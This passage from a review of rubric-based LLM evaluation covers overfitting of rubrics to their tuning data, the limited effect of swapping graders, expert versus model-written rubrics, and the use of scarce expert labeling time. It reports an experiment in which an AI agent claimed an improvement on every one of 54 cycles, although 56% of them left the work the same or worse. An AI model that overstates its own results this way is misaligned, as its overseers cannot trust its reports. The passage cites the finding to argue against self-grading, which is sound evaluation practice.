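Asgari and colleagues' SummEdits results show the same problem with real data. The regression test used the same 46 summaries from which Opus had learned the rubric. On those summaries, a harmful revision seemed to wrongly fail only one more accurate summary, so it passed the gate. On the other 100 summaries, the share of accurate ones that passed was about 20 percentage points lower than at the start. Nagl recommends splitting the data by task instead of by answer, because a prompt tuned on some answers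 to an exam question may do well on other answers to that question but badly on new questions.

The evidence for using different people or models for the items, the labels and the grading is more mixed. There is good evidence against letting a system approve its own work. Jarmak cites an experiment by Park and Choi in which an AI agent tried to improve a piece of work over 54 cycles. The agent reported an improvement every time, so a gate that relied on its verdict accepted every cycle, but in 56% of them the work had stayed the same or become worse.

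Replacing only the grader may achieve little, because a new grader that follows a bad rubric will usually reproduce its faults. When Asgari and colleagues gave the same yes-or-no checks to Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the share of correct reports that passed changed by only a few percentage points. All three models are from Anthropic, so graders from other companies might differ more.

Expert rubrics are generally better than model-written ones in the comparisons Nagl reviews, but they are expensive. For one Chinese legal benchmark, each question and its rubric took about three hours of expert time. Nagl suggests that a model could write a first draft and mark where each criterion came from, such as the task, the expert's solution or its own assumptions. An expert would then review the draft before any grading starts. Nobody has yet shown that this produces rubrics as good as those experts write,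 at a reasonable cost. The draft could also influence the expert who reviews it, just as examiners may be influenced by marks they have seen.

A team with little expert time should probably use it for labeling. In Asgari and colleagues' main task, 36 pass-or-fail labels without written explanations improved the rubric far more than several rounds of self-review. The same experts should label a separate set for the final test, because the first set was used to revise the rubric and can no longer show how well the rubric works on new reports.
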